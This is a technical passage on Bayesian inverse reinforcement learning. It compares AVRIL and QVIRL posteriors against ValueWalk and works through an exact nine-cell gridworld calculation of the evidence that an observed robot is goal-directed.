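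AVRIL was tested on intensive care records, a small gridworld and three simulated control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander). In one medical task it had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, and in the other it also had to predict whether they would give antibiotics. The control tasks used 1 to 15 recorded runs for training and 300 test episodes. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision on both medical tasks and could match the demonstrator on the control tasks.

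The objective AVRIL maximises is not a bound on the evidence. Cai and Yuan (2026), who adapt AVRIL in *X-KD* to train small language models from larger ones, point out that its likelihood is not conditioned on the reward. In addition, the λ term is a log density, so its value changes with the units of reward and can grow without limit as q narrows.

AVRIL's posterior is also often far too narrow. On a nine-cell grid in the 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five cells where the true standard deviation was between 40 and 64. Using such a q in the real bound would lower the bound by at least 4.8 nats for each of those cells, treating the cells as independent and Gaussian. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior essentially the same as the prior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian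 Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found the uncertainty estimates unreliable and went back to PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) puts the distribution on the Q-values instead. Its method, QVIRL, learns a mean and variance for each Q-value and the correlations between them, then derives the distribution of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with AVRIL on 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They treated 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the true posterior. In the last column of the table, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an optimal one.

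| Method | Distance from the ValueWalk posterior | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Score of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

They also ran QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a highway-driving simulation and two Atari games. In Pong it scored 19.7, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces no posterior. In Space Invaders it scored 701, against 740 for IQ-Learn.

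QVIRL's posterior is therefore good, at least on small grids, but its objective, which Bajgar and colleagues call "ELBO-like", still isn't the evidence. The objective averages the probability of each action over q and then takes the logarithm, whereas the true ELBO takes the logarithm first. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the objective is never below the ELBO. When q is the exact posterior, the objective exceeds the evidence, which makes a system look more goal-directed. For the direct path and the four corners, it then gives −4.46 instead of −4.67.

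On the larger tasks QVIRL also uses a hand-set weight on the divergence term, and on Lunar Lander and the highway task it adjusts the prior during training. Both changes are reasonable for learning a policy, but they mean the objective can no longer be used as an estimate of P(D). The experiments also set β to the value that generated the demonstrations. Neither Chan and van der Schaar nor Bajgar and colleagues report the evidence or check their objective against an exact value of it.

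### An exact calculation on nine cells

For a small MDP, the observer can compute the evidence exactly. Suppose the robot takes the direct path (east, east, north, north) three times, and the experimenter carries it back to the start after each trip. The observer can score these 12 moves as follows.

1. **List the rewards before looking at the record.** Here there are nine, each with a reward of 1 in a single cell and a weight of 1/9. The zero reward belongs with the goal-free models.
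2. **Solve each one.** Nine runs of a planning algorithm give all the Q-values. They don't depend on β, unlike the soft Q-values behind MEG, which would need a new solution for every β.
3. **Average over β.** This example uses 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with equal weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise put a prior on this parameter instead of fixing it. A finer grid should give nearly the same answer.
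4. **Compute the agent mixture.** Multiply the 12 action probabilities for each of the 45 combinations of reward and β, then take the weighted average. The result is M_g = 5.45 × 10⁻⁴, or −7.51 in logs.
5. **Compute the goal-free mixture on the same moves.** With separate unknown frequencies for each cell, the robot makes the same choice three times in four cells, so M_d = (1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6)⁴ = 6.25 × 10⁻⁶, or −11.98 in logs.
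6. **Subtract, then repeat with other priors and rivals.** The log odds are 4.47 nats, a 98.9% probability of an agent.

The table repeats the calculation for three priors and four rival models. In the last column, the top right corner has a weight of 1/900 and the other eight cells share the rest. In the last row, 1/32 of the goal-free model's weight goes to a program that plans with the same goals.

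| Goal-free model | Four corners | Nine cells | Top right at 1/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing | 9.93 | 9.12 | 4.54 |
| One set of unknown frequencies | 6.25 | 5.43 | 0.86 |
| Unknown frequencies for each cell | 5.28 | 4.47 | −0.11 |
| The same, plus a planner | 3.32 | 3.16 | −0.11 |

The probability of an agent ranges from 47% to 99.995%. Fixing β would widen this range. With nine cells and separate frequencies, the log odds are −0.45 at β = 1 and 5.60 at β = 8.

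The observer can also find an upper limit on the evidence without choosing a prior. Llorente and colleagues note that the evidence always lies between the smallest and largest likelihood, and that a suitable prior can put it anywhere in between. The largest of the 45 likelihoods here is 0.0151, so no prior over these combinations can raise the log odds relative to separate frequencies above 7.8 nats.

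Checking that the probabilities of all possible records under the agent model add up to 1 catches most normalisation errors. A single trip of four moves has 256 possible records, and with the Laplace prior as printed in 2007, their probabilities would add up to 512.

Enumeration becomes impossible as the board grows. If each cell can have a reward of −1, 0 or 1, nine cells allow 19,683 reward functions, which a computer can handle, but an eight-by-eight board allows about 3 × 10³⁰. The observer then has to use one of the estimators, and can check its accuracy on the nine-cell board. A variational method that kept only the most probable combination, the top right corner with β = 8, would give −8.00 for these three trips instead of −7.51.
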